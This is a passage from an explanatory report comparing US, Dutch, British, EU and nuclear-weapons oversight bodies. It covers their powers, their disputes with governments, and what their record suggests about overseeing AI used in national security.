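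The new board got its first full-time chair in May 2013, shortly before the Snowden leaks. It published its report on the phone records programme in January 2014. The board reviewed the cases that the agencies cited as successes and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members also concluded that the programme was illegal. A federal appeals court agreed with their reading of the statute in May 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next month.

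### Does hearing one side make the court dependent?

More than a dozen judges of the surveillance court had approved the phone records programme over those seven years, and none wrote a full explanation of its legal basis until August 2013, after the leak. Critics attribute this to the court hearing only from the government. The judges get their facts from one party and have nobody to point out weak arguments, so over time they may come to see the work as the government does. Between 1979 and 2012 the court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications for surveillance. Walton, by then its presiding judge, told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance" and had to rely on what the government told it.

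The rejection rate understates how often judges object, because government lawyers withdraw or rewrite applications that a judge dislikes. Walton's staff counted applications for three months in 2013 and found that about a quarter had changed substantially after the court's questions. All three failures in the table reached a judge because government lawyers, who have a duty to self-report, disclosed facts that damaged their own side. They had good reasons to do so, since misleading a judge can end a lawyer's career and the programme needed the court's approval again within months.

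Self-reporting caught breaches of written rules, but it did not reveal that a programme had a doubtful legal basis or produced almost nothing of value, because no official had a duty to report those problems. It also failed when the people preparing an application left out awkward facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications the court had approved for the FBI to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

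Congress tried to meet the criticism in 2015 by having the court appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue in important cases. These lawyers made a difference in 2018, when they objected to proposed FBI rules that did not require analysts to record which searches were for Americans or their reasons for searching. Judge James Boasberg refused to approve the rules, and the government lost its appeal in 2019. The Justice Department's lawyers later relied on such records to check searches. The court depends on the government for its facts, but it has still ruled against the government, and it works noticeably better when a lawyer argues the other side.

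### The board as a model for overseeing AI

In July 2024 the board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism, where outside experts discussed its benefits and its risks to privacy and civil liberties. By January 2025 the board was also preparing a report on facial recognition in aviation security.

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, argued from the board's record that Congress should expand it or create a similar one to oversee national security AI. The board was outside the agencies, its reports had mentioned no trouble getting information, and it had told the public how secret programmes worked and whether they were effective. It could also advise an agency before a programme started, which for AI would mean commenting on a system before analysts came to depend on it.

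The same article also described the board's limits. Its mandate covers counterterrorism, which leaves out AI used for other purposes, such as catching foreign spies. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general alone. Apart from the chair, members work part-time, and only one had ever served a full six years. Since its creation, the board had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups. One member criticised the board for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet traffic.

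An AI overseer would also struggle to use the surveillance court's method. An FBI search leaves a log entry that a lawyer can compare with a written rule. But if a model wrongly ranks someone as a likely terrorist, the log may still record an authorised use of the software. The alert list is a warning, because the agency that ran it misdescribed it for years even though it was a fairly simple matching tool. Someone would have to test the model itself, and a board with one technologist could not do much of that.

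### The board loses its quorum

On 21 January 2025, three days before the inspectors general were dismissed, a White House official emailed the board's three Democratic members to say that the president would dismiss them if they did not resign within two days. The email gave no reason. When one of them, Travis LeBlanc, asked for a copy of the president's order, the official replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action". The dismissals left the board with one member, the Republican Beth Williams, two short of the three it needs for a quorum.

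The government argued in court that the board could still finish projects already open and issue reports by its staff or individual members. That allows some work to continue, but a report from a single member of the president's party cannot be as credible as the 2014 report, in which members of both parties set out where they agreed and disagreed.

LeBlanc and another dismissed member, the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. Their case came before Walton, the judge who had dealt with the alert list in 2009. On 21 May 2025 Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the board to take both members back. The statute does not expressly limit removal, but Walton inferred a limit from the board's structure and purpose, including the changes Congress made in 2007.

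Six weeks later, three appeals judges suspended the order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) held that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power of removal. Courts had inferred an unwritten limit only for bodies that decide legal cases, and the board only analyses and advises. The full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension, and the judges then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025).

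The appeal was apparently still open on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members. James had also helped represent members of Congress who supported the board members in the case. Victory would now do little to revive the board, because Felten could have served only until January 2026, and LeBlanc and Williams together would still be one short of a quorum.

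### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

The appeals judges were waiting for the Supreme Court to decide the case of Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, which had also held up part of the inspectors general's lawsuit. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions from dismissal except for causes like neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Court overruled it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone else who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers that made the commission executive in the majority's view: issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing in federal court.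 The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the majority had not explained how far its rule reached.

The privacy board has none of those three powers. The majority declined to define executive power fully, but wrote that an agency exercises it when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". One could argue that Congress may therefore still protect the members of a body that only investigates and reports, but this is uncertain because the board sits inside the executive branch. Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but the examples given were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) noted. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a case from a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations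 Board who wanted to test whether that board's protections had survived, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

Even on the hopeful reading, *Slaughter* leaves LeBlanc with the problem that the statute never expressly protected board members from removal. Their lack of power may allow Congress to protect them, but it is also why the appeals judges refused to infer that Congress had done so. Congress could add express protection to the statute, though the president could veto it.

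If an AI overseer can order a company to withdraw a model, the president can now probably dismiss its leaders at will, because it is acting against a private party. Congress may be able to protect the leaders of a purely advisory overseer from dismissal, but departments can ignore its advice. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can protect the leaders of an overseer whose orders bind only the government.

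The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit presidential control by other means, such as requiring a quorum before a commission can act. This makes sense for a regulator, since a president who wants new regulations has to keep enough members in place. But a quorum rule gives a president more control over a watchdog, because a president who dislikes its reports can stop them by dismissing its members. Members of Congress argued in a brief supporting LeBlanc and Felten, published by Senator Wyden's office (2025), that removal at will would let a president take the board below its quorum, "crippling the Board and hampering congressional oversight". A better rule for a watchdog would let the remaining members keep investigating and publishing.

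### Section 702 in late 2026

The dismissals came while the board was working on a report about Section 702, which was due to expire in April 2026. LeBlanc and Felten told the court that, without them, the board was unlikely to finish the report before Congress had to vote. The government called this speculative, since the board had published a long report on the subject in 2023 and needed only to update it.

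Congress extended the law briefly, then let it lapse in June. Democrats had refused to renew it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). The surveillance continues because the court had already approved another year of it on 17 March. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this approval lets officials compel companies to help until March 2027.

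The March ruling is still secret. A US senator has disclosed that the court "found major compliance problems", but the public does not know what they were. When the government misses a publication deadline set by Congress, somebody has to go to court to enforce it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the ruling on 24 November, arguing that the 180-day deadline had passed on 13 September. The group says the intelligence director's office agreed in October to handle its request quickly and then stopped replying.

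Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Democratic-majority Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are also pushing for a vote before then. Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". If the plan succeeds and the ruling stays secret, Congress will renew the programme before the public learns what the court found wrong with it.

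## European overseers that can forbid intelligence and police operations

In the Netherlands, an independent committee rules on each phone tap and hack, and except in emergencies the intelligence agencies may not start until it has found the operation lawful. The US surveillance court, by comparison, approves the rules for a whole programme once a year. Britain also has a form of prior approval, and the EU's data protection supervisor can order the police agency Europol to delete data it already holds. US inspectors general have no comparable power. European governments have more than once changed the law in response to European overseers' decisions.

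### How the Dutch committee approves an operation

The Netherlands has two intelligence agencies, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. A 2017 law, in force since May 2018, divides their oversight between two bodies. Parliament nominates the members of both bodies for six-year terms. The TIB (Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden, roughly "review committee for the use of powers") decides whether an operation may start. The CTIVD, the review committee on the intelligence and security services, checks the agencies' conduct both during operations and afterwards.

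Suppose the AIVD wants to hack a hosting company that has done nothing wrong, because Russian spies rent one of its servers. The agency must first ask the interior minister for permission (the MIVD asks the defence minister). If the minister agrees, the request goes to the TIB's three members, two with long experience as judges or in the courts and one technical expert. They check whether the hack is necessary, whether the harm is proportionate to the purpose, whether a milder method would do, whether the agency has aimed it as narrowly as possible and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements. If it fails any of these tests, the hack may not go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, after which the agency has to apply again.

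According to the TIB's annual report for 2025, it reviewed 4,615 requests that year and found 206 of them unlawful, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% in 2024. More than a quarter of the AIVD's unlawful requests and about 15% of the MIVD's resulted from avoidable omissions, which the committee partly blames on the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. Others concerned when the agencies may tap or hack people and companies not suspected of anything in order to reach someone else. The agencies often wanted to do this, and the TIB allowed it less often than they wished.

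As with the American court, a low refusal rate can mean either that the agencies are careful or that the committee is lenient. The outcomes of the refused requests are more informative. After nearly 70% of refusals, the agency submitted a corrected or narrower request and got approval, so the committee changed how those operations worked. Sixty requests, about one a week, were never approved.

The TIB also has to look at results when the agencies ask for renewals. Since 2018 the agencies have had the power to collect internet traffic in bulk from fibre-optic cables, mostly the traffic of people they will never investigate. The TIB reported that cable interception had yielded about as much as a targeted hack in some investigations, and apparently nothing in others. It thought the volume of data was out of proportion to the relevant information obtained so far, and it takes this into account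 when considering renewals. The US privacy board also examined whether collecting phone records had produced useful results, but only after the programme had run for years.

The TIB does all this with 17 staff and a budget of €2.15 million from the prime minister's ministry. The two have shared a building since April 2025, although the TIB has its own secure room there.

### Direct access to the agencies' systems

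The CTIVD's inspectors can search the agencies' computers directly instead of waiting for files. Agency staff must answer their questions, under oath if necessary. The committee chooses its own subjects. The agencies see its drafts and point out state secrets, but the law requires the CTIVD to publish as much as it can and give the rest to ministers and parliament's intelligence committee.

Under the 2017 law, the CTIVD's oversight division can declare a practice unlawful but cannot stop it. According to the CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, the division told the agencies in December 2023 that some of their standing cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no adequate legal basis. It told the ministers in April 2024 and wrote to parliament in February 2025. The ministers disagreed that anything was unlawful, and the agencies promised to write policy rules for the partnerships.

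The CTIVD's complaints division, by contrast, can issue binding orders. In June 2022 it upheld a complaint by Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and ordered the agencies to destroy five bulk datasets. A bulk dataset is a large collection of personal data, sometimes millions of lines long, mostly about people the agencies are not investigating and never will. Analysts use these datasets, for example, to match a phone number to a name or find a suspect's contacts.

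Four years later, CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examined how the agencies handle such data and found several cases in which employees could see restricted data without authorisation, which was unlawful. Nobody was in overall charge of the datasets. Departments worked in different ways and sometimes failed to recognise a collection as a bulk dataset, so they did not apply the special rules to it. The committee considered the written safeguards adequate and found the main problems in how the agencies applied them, which the TIB could hardly have discovered by reading requests.

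The report has no secret version or secret annex, whereas the Pentagon inspector's report on Maven is entirely classified. The two ministers also answered it in public, in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the letter they sent to parliament with the report on 1 July. They accepted most of the recommendations, including better logs of who looks at which data, and conceded that the agencies had no legal basis for a long-standing practice of keeping some mostly technical datasets outside the bulk data rules. They promised to address this in the next intelligence law.

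### The agencies' case for fewer checks beforehand

The agencies argue that prior approval is too slow for cyber operations. State hackers can move to a new server in an afternoon, and they may move again while the agency writes a new request, gets a minister's signature and waits for the TIB. The TIB deals with about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's decision. Although that is quick for a legal review, it is slow for tracking hackers.

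The 2017 law has an emergency route in which the minister gives permission orally, the operation starts at once, and the TIB reviews it afterwards. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the agency must destroy everything it collected. The agencies used this route for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. In July 2024 both overseers complained that, in most emergency cases over the previous six months, the written request had not reached the TIB as promptly as the law requires. The emergency route addresses much of the objection about speed, but it doesn't reduce the workload of repeated requests or resolve disputes in which the TIB reads the law more strictly than ministers do.

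In 2022 the government proposed a temporary law for investigations into countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands, such as Russia and China. One of the two overseers, the CTIVD, broadly supported the law's principles. The other, the TIB, warned that agencies could widen an operation without a prior check, and that cable interception would extend to domestic internet traffic and streaming services.

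Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert and a former AIVD employee, resigned over the plan in September 2022. The draft law would have taken away much of the TIB's role in judging the risks of a hack in advance, such as crashing a stranger's computer or leaving a hole that criminals could later use. Resigning allowed Hubert to argue against the law in public, but parliament passed it in March 2024. About:intel's *Discussion Prompt*, which introduces a debate on the law, describes the agencies' view that they urgently needed it and their critics' fear of a digital dragnet.

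The law took effect on 1 July 2024 and applies alongside the 2017 law.

| Step | Under the 2017 law | Under the temporary law |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting a computer system before a hack | The minister approves and the TIB reviews | The head of the agency approves and the CTIVD supervises |
| Technical risks of a hack | The TIB checks them beforehand | The CTIVD supervises them during the operation |
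| Adding a server or device that a target has started to use | Often needs new approval | The agency adds it and reports this to the CTIVD |
| Exploring which cable traffic might be useful | The agencies must justify each channel | No requirement to target particular channels |
| Keeping bulk data from hacks and other special powers | Up to 18 months | The minister can extend this by a year at a time, under CTIVD supervision |
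| Collecting phone traffic and location data in real time | No review by the TIB | The TIB reviews beforehand |

The last row shows that the law also added a prior check. Where the law moved checks, it made the CTIVD's supervision binding. The CTIVD can stop an operation immediately, as the Dutch technology magazine Computable notes.

Moving a check from the TIB to the CTIVD changes its coverage as well as its timing. The TIB reviews every request, while the CTIVD chooses which operations to examine and cannot undo damage that a hack has already caused. However, the CTIVD can see what the agency did, while the TIB sees only what the agency says it intends to do. The exchange could have been fair if the CTIVD had been ready to take over when the TIB stepped back, but its full binding supervision was not in place until 1 October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. Ministers had told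 parliament in June 2025, though, that the agencies were not yet using the law fully.

There is little evidence that the law has made operations faster. In 2025 only 70 requests to the TIB, 1.5% of the total, were made under it. That figure understates the law's use, because some steps no longer need to go before the TIB. The TIB refused three of the 70. Ministers can now appeal against its refusals to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, and in May 2025 they won the first case. The court found that the TIB had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the MIVD planned to reduce the data it collected.

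A right of appeal is reasonable, because a body that can forbid operations can make mistakes. But the TIB now has to write every refusal it issues under the law to stand up in court. It reports that some operations have taken longer as a result, though the government wanted them to go faster.

The TIB also takes more account of operational needs than the complaints about delay suggest. In one case it foresaw that it would have to refuse, under the temporary law, to renew an operation that had run for years. It suggested that the agency also apply under the older law and approved that request immediately, so the operation continued. A sceptic might think this was too helpful, but the committee explained that an interruption during an appeal could have harmed national security.

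### The position in 2026

The cabinet now wants to replace the whole system. The bill it published on 28 August 2026 would reduce checks before operations and increase checks during them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe wet geeft inlichtingendiensten veel meer ruimte* (2026). Some permissions would last six months instead of three. Once the agencies designated a target an "obvious adversary", such as a Russian spy or a terrorist organisation, they could use nearly all their powers against it for a year without a request for each one. Bulk interception, taking DNA and entering homes would still need separate review.

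The bill would also merge the TIB and the CTIVD into one body, the College van Toetsing en Toezicht. Both overseers asked for the merger because they wanted one body to follow an operation from the first request to the deletion of the data, with binding powers throughout. But on 9 September they declared the bill "not in balance", because it expands the agencies' powers while weakening independent review. Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026) reports that they also think the new body would have too little money and too few staff.

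Hubert told the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag that two of the present six members would disappear (*Nieuwe spionagewet*, 2026). Rowin Jansen, who teaches national security law, said in the same article that a new law was needed because technology has changed since 2017 and Russia is waging a hybrid war against the West. He added that a merged overseer might work better. But he also thought the many small changes added up to far more freedom for the agencies, and warned that flexible rules are dangerous in the hands of an autocrat.

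The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, says the threshold for using the agencies' powers will stay as high. The bill went out for public consultation, and the cabinet has said it will consider changes afterwards. The Dutch human rights institute asked in October for "effective safeguards and robust oversight", according to Nieuws.nl's *College* (2026). The government expects the new law to take effect in the summer of 2028. Until then, the TIB and the CTIVD keep their present powers.

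### Britain's double lock

Britain already has one office that both approves warrants and carries out inspections. Under the "double lock" in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant for interception or hacking, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency, the operation can begin with only the minister's signature, but a Commissioner must review the warrant within three working days.

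The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and a team of inspectors who visit the agencies and police forces. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister. But the commissioner is far better protected from dismissal than American inspectors general are, because removal requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament except in a few cases, such as a prison sentence.

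The commissioner also has a Technology Advisory Panel of scientists and other specialists, who explain how new technology changes what the powers can do and how agencies could use them less intrusively. The panel only advises, whereas the Dutch technical expert votes on every request. The panel offers a wider range of knowledge, but judges don't have to consult it about a particular warrant.

The double lock did not reveal the most serious known failure of the period. MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted material on a computer system where it could not be sure who had copied the data or whether anyone had deleted it on time. A warrant is lawful only if there are safeguards on copying and deletion, and MI5 had assured ministers and judges that there were. Its senior managers knew of serious problems by early 2018 but told the commissioner only in February 2019.

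Adrian Fulford, the commissioner at the time, concluded that MI5 had undoubtedly handled data unlawfully, and that judges could not lawfully have approved the warrants had they known about it. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International then took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the agencies. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 until 2019, and that the Home Office had failed to follow up warning signs. It did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

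So for more than a year, judges approved warrants based on assurances that MI5's own managers had reason to doubt. An inspector who can search an agency's systems without waiting for it to report a problem is more likely to find one, though the CTIVD's 2026 report shows that similar faults can persist even with direct access.

Britain has since relaxed one prior check. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created a lighter procedure for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The head of an agency authorises each such dataset, and a judge must approve the decision unless a judge has already approved the category it falls into. The agencies had asked for this partly to make it easier to train machine-learning models. The security minister, Jarvis (2025), described the Act as targeted changes to help agencies meet evolving threats as technology changes.

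### The order to Europol

Europol, the EU's police agency, receives data from national police forces, including the contents of seized phones and computers. A 2016 EU regulation allowed it to process data only about certain groups, chiefly suspects, convicted criminals, their contacts, witnesses and victims. In September 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees how EU bodies use personal data, reprimanded Europol for keeping large datasets without determining which people in them belonged to these groups.

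Europol improved some of its procedures but did not set a clear time limit for keeping unsorted data, so the EDPS issued a binding order on 3 January 2022. The order required Europol to sort each new dataset within six months and then delete anything about people with no established link to crime. Europol got twelve months to do this for the data it already held, which the *Guardian* put at four petabytes or more.

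A revision of Europol's regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, superseding the deadline for the old data before it arrived. It allowed the agency up to 18 months to sort new data, and in some cases three years. Two transitional articles let Europol keep using an old dataset for a current investigation if the national authorities that had supplied it asked. The European Parliament and the member states had legalized what the order forbade, less than six months after the supervisor issued it. The revision also let Europol use personal data to develop and train algorithms.

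In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the two articles. It argued that legislators had undermined its independence by retroactively cancelling one of its decisions. A year later the court dismissed the case as inadmissible, finding that the EDPS had no right to bring it because the articles did not directly affect the supervisor's own legal position. The court therefore did not decide whether legislators may override a supervisor in this way. The EDPS appealed to the Court of Justice.

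### Changing the law in public

The Dutch deletion order of June 2022 required the agencies to destroy the five datasets. The government then added to its temporary law a procedure for keeping such data longer. In both cases, a binding decision seems to have led the government to change the law.

Both reform processes, however, had begun before the decisions. The European Commission had proposed revising Europol's regulation in December 2020, 13 months before the order, and a Dutch evaluation committee had recommended changes to the 2017 law in January 2021. The decisions made the reforms more urgent and shaped particular clauses. Legislators added two transitional articles to Europol's regulation during the final negotiations, and these are hard to explain except as a response to the order.

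The British case doesn't fit the pattern. After the MI5 affair, nobody needed a new law because judges kept approving warrants once the agency had promised to improve. The 2024 relaxation of the law did not follow a refusal either. Governments seem to rewrite the law when an overseer refuses and stands by the refusal.

A government can disagree with a recommendation, as the Dutch ministers did over the partnerships with companies, but it has to obey a binding order, appeal it or ask the legislature to change the law. Going to the legislature exposes the government's reasons to opponents, journalists and experts. When Hubert resigned, he could point to a published bill, which the senator who objected to the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act could not do.

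But the public sees only part of the dispute. The TIB's individual refusals are secret, so most Dutch legislators voted on the dispute without being able to read its details. Europol's transitional articles were introduced late, so nobody had assessed their effects when the Commission made its proposal.

A binding order still seems useful even if legislators can cancel it in six months. An elected parliament is entitled to decide that the police may keep more data, but after such an order it has to take responsibility for that decision. The orders are worth less if parliament changes the law every time the overseer refuses. In 2025 the TIB objected to operations against people nobody suspects and to the bulk collection of their data. If the 2026 bill passes unchanged, the TIB will apply several of its tests less often.

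### What the overseers have said about AI

Prior approval suits actions such as a phone tap, which has a start date and a known target. AI mostly matters later, when an agency searches and combines data it has already collected. The CTIVD wrote in June 2026 that AI could make bulk data more useful and more intrusive. It recommended a method for deciding when to assess several datasets together, because analysts can combine the results.

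This was the only recommendation the ministers rejected outright. They replied that it might force the agencies to judge every dataset in light of all the others, which would put even harmless ones under strict rules. That would burden the agencies, but software that links lists of phone numbers, travellers and addresses can reconstruct much of a person's life, even though each list may reveal little by itself.

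The new bill's wording raises the same problem. Hubert points out that the text refers to "automation", and only the explanatory notes make clear that this includes algorithms and AI. Hubert also worries about a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose it searches data on a million people, of whom 100 are terrorists, and errs on 1% of each group. It will find 99 of the terrorists and wrongly flag 9,999 other people, so about 99% of the people it flags will be innocent. How much harm this does depends on what an analyst has to check before acting. The TIB and the CTIVD have both questioned whether the bill's provisions on AI are necessary and proportionate.

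In autumn 2025 the CTIVD announced a study of how the two agencies use AI and automated data analysis. It wanted an overview of the applications and the risks to citizens' rights before deciding whether to investigate their lawfulness. So the CTIVD started without an overview, even though it has direct access to every system. American inspectors similarly found gaps in the NSA's own inventory.

In Britain, the Technology Advisory Panel has published an aid to help public authorities judge whether a use of AI is proportionate. The EDPS has the more formal role of supervising Europol under the EU's AI Act, which exempts national security but not ordinary policing. In November 2025, the EDPS also issued guidance to EU bodies on managing the risks of AI systems. These overseers mostly specialise in law and data protection, whereas measuring how often a model is wrong is closer to the work of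 the UK AI Security Institute.

They also depend on records that the agencies do not yet keep. The CTIVD asked the Dutch agencies to look into automated "data lineage", which traces each piece of information from its source to its final use. The ministers agreed to study it but warned about storage capacity and the state of existing systems. Without these records, an inspector may be unable to tell whether a model's mistake led the agency to hack somebody.

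## The civilian board that oversees US nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) employs mostly engineers and scientists, whereas intelligence overseers in Europe and the United States rely mainly on lawyers and auditors. Its staff examine the plants where the US government makes, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons. They work inside secret sites and publish much of what they find. The board cannot shut down a plant, but the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations and give reasons.

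### The gap left by the division of 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear weapons programme in 1947. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the commission the additional jobs of promoting the new industry and regulating its safety. Critics thought an agency whose success depended on new reactors would regulate them too leniently. By the early 1970s they were accusing the commission of ignoring its own experts' doubts about emergency cooling systems.

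Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors but had almost no authority over the weapons plants. Those went to a separate energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. So the reform addressed the conflict of interest in civilian nuclear power but not in weapons. The department ran the weapons plants through contractors, wrote most of the safety rules and judged whether the plants complied.

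The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, reports in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) that production took priority over safety during the Cold War. By the 1980s journalists were reporting contaminated air, soil and water, and safety violations involving radioactive materials. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl further weakened trust in the Department of Energy's ability to check itself, and in September 1988 Congress created the board.

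Congress left safety regulation with the Department of Energy. The board's law, reprinted in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), still describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the plants. It also gives the board, as an outsider, access to the same information as the Secretary.

### Inspectors, information and formal advice

The president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. Members have no express protection from dismissal. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. None may work for the department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them.

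The board's staff of about 110 cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites, including Los Alamos in New Mexico and Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The board posts their weekly reports online, along with monthly reports on the other five sites. The Secretary of Energy must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, and may refuse only people who lack a clearance or do not need the access for their duties. The board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it may see weapons information it needs for its work on the plants.

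The board can also order the Secretary to report to it. In fiscal year 2024, it questioned the design of a plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their senses and leave before being exposed to any radiation. The board asked the department for a written report and a briefing on this assumption.

A formal recommendation goes further because it starts a timetable set by law. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and another year to carry it out, and must explain to Congress if it needs longer. If the danger is imminent or severe, the president decides whether to accept the recommendation and gives Congress the reasons. Classified information is exempt from publication throughout.

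### A recommendation the department refused

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, increases the power of nuclear warheads. About half of it decays every 12 years, so the Savannah River Site must keep replenishing the supply. In June 2019 the board warned that accidents at the site's tritium plants could expose a significant number of people to enough radiation to make them acutely ill or kill them, according to the Federal Register (2020). Its Recommendation 2019-2 called for stronger controls and better safety programmes.

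| Step | Time the law allows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The board issues its recommendation | The department first gets 30 days to comment on a draft | 11 June 2019 |
| The Secretary accepts or rejects it | 45 days from publication, or up to 90 if the board agrees | Rejected, 10 September 2019 |
| The board reaffirms or revises it | No deadline | Reaffirmed, 5 December 2019 |
| The Secretary makes a final decision | 30 days | Rejected, 3 January 2020 |
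| The department publishes its reasons and reports to Congress | No deadline | June 2020 |

This was the first time the department had rejected one of the board's recommendations, according to *An Ominous Sign for Safety at DOE Sites* (2019), a press release from the campaign group SRS Watch. The DNFSB (2019) reaffirmed its advice, writing that officials had briefed it but "did not dispute our technical analysis". Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for warheads, replied that the public and the workers already had adequate protection. She added that work under way at the plants would deal with the board's concerns, so doing more would duplicate it.

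Both sides could have been right about the facts. An accident could kill many people and still be so unlikely that officials consider the protection adequate. If the board's account of the briefing is fair, the two sides differed mainly over how much risk to accept. The law leaves that decision to the Secretary, who is also responsible for supplying the tritium.

The trade publication Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor pointed out that Congress could not make the department accept the advice either. But in October 2023 the board used its power to demand information and told the department to report every year on its safety improvements at the tritium plants. The department missed the report due in April 2026.

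The procedure did not produce the changes the board wanted, but within seven months it put the danger, the refusal and the responsible official's name on the public record. The Pentagon inspector's one recommendation on Maven, by contrast, is secret.

### The 2018 order and Congress's reply

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for its dealings with the board. Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB* (2018) lists the main changes. The order defined the public whose safety the board considers as people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers most exposed to an accident. It also restricted access to draft documents, internal deliberations, and information about facilities that the department had placed in lower hazard categories. The alliance wanted the department to pause the order until local governments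 and others could comment.

The board's staff calculated that the order could confine oversight to 29% of the facilities, according to a DNFSB (2018) presentation. It would leave the board no role at the department's underground waste repository in New Mexico. By the following April, staff at one site had been unable to get into certain meetings twice in a row, board member Joyce Connery said at a public meeting (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

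In December 2019, Congress amended the board's law to replace "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access". The amendment also applied the duty to facilities in every hazard category and narrowed the grounds for refusal. Every six months, the board and the Secretary must each send Congress a list of the written requests the Secretary has refused, and the Secretary must give reasons. The department replaced the order in June 2020. GAO later found that parts of the old order were inconsistent with the law and that the new version had not removed all the concerns. In 2022, at Congress's direction, the board and the department signed an agreement on access.

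Congress sided with the board, though it took 19 months. European legislators instead changed the law in favour of Europol, the police agency, after its supervisor ordered it to delete data.

### From five members to one

The board last had all five members in 2017. The next year, outside reviewers found the members so divided that staff had lost confidence in them. When Congress amended the law in 2019, it also stopped members from staying on after their terms ended, unless their departure would leave the board without its quorum of three. Board officials told GAO that the aim was to replace members who did not work well together.

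The change later made the board's position worse. Connery, by then the chair, left in January 2025, and only two members remained. When Thomas Summers's term ended in October, he could not stay, because the board no longer had a quorum to preserve. That left Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

The president did not have to dismiss anyone to leave the board short of members. The law requires the president to nominate a successor within 180 days of a term's end or explain the delay to a Senate committee, but it sets no penalty for doing neither. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) still said the White House had failed to nominate enough members.

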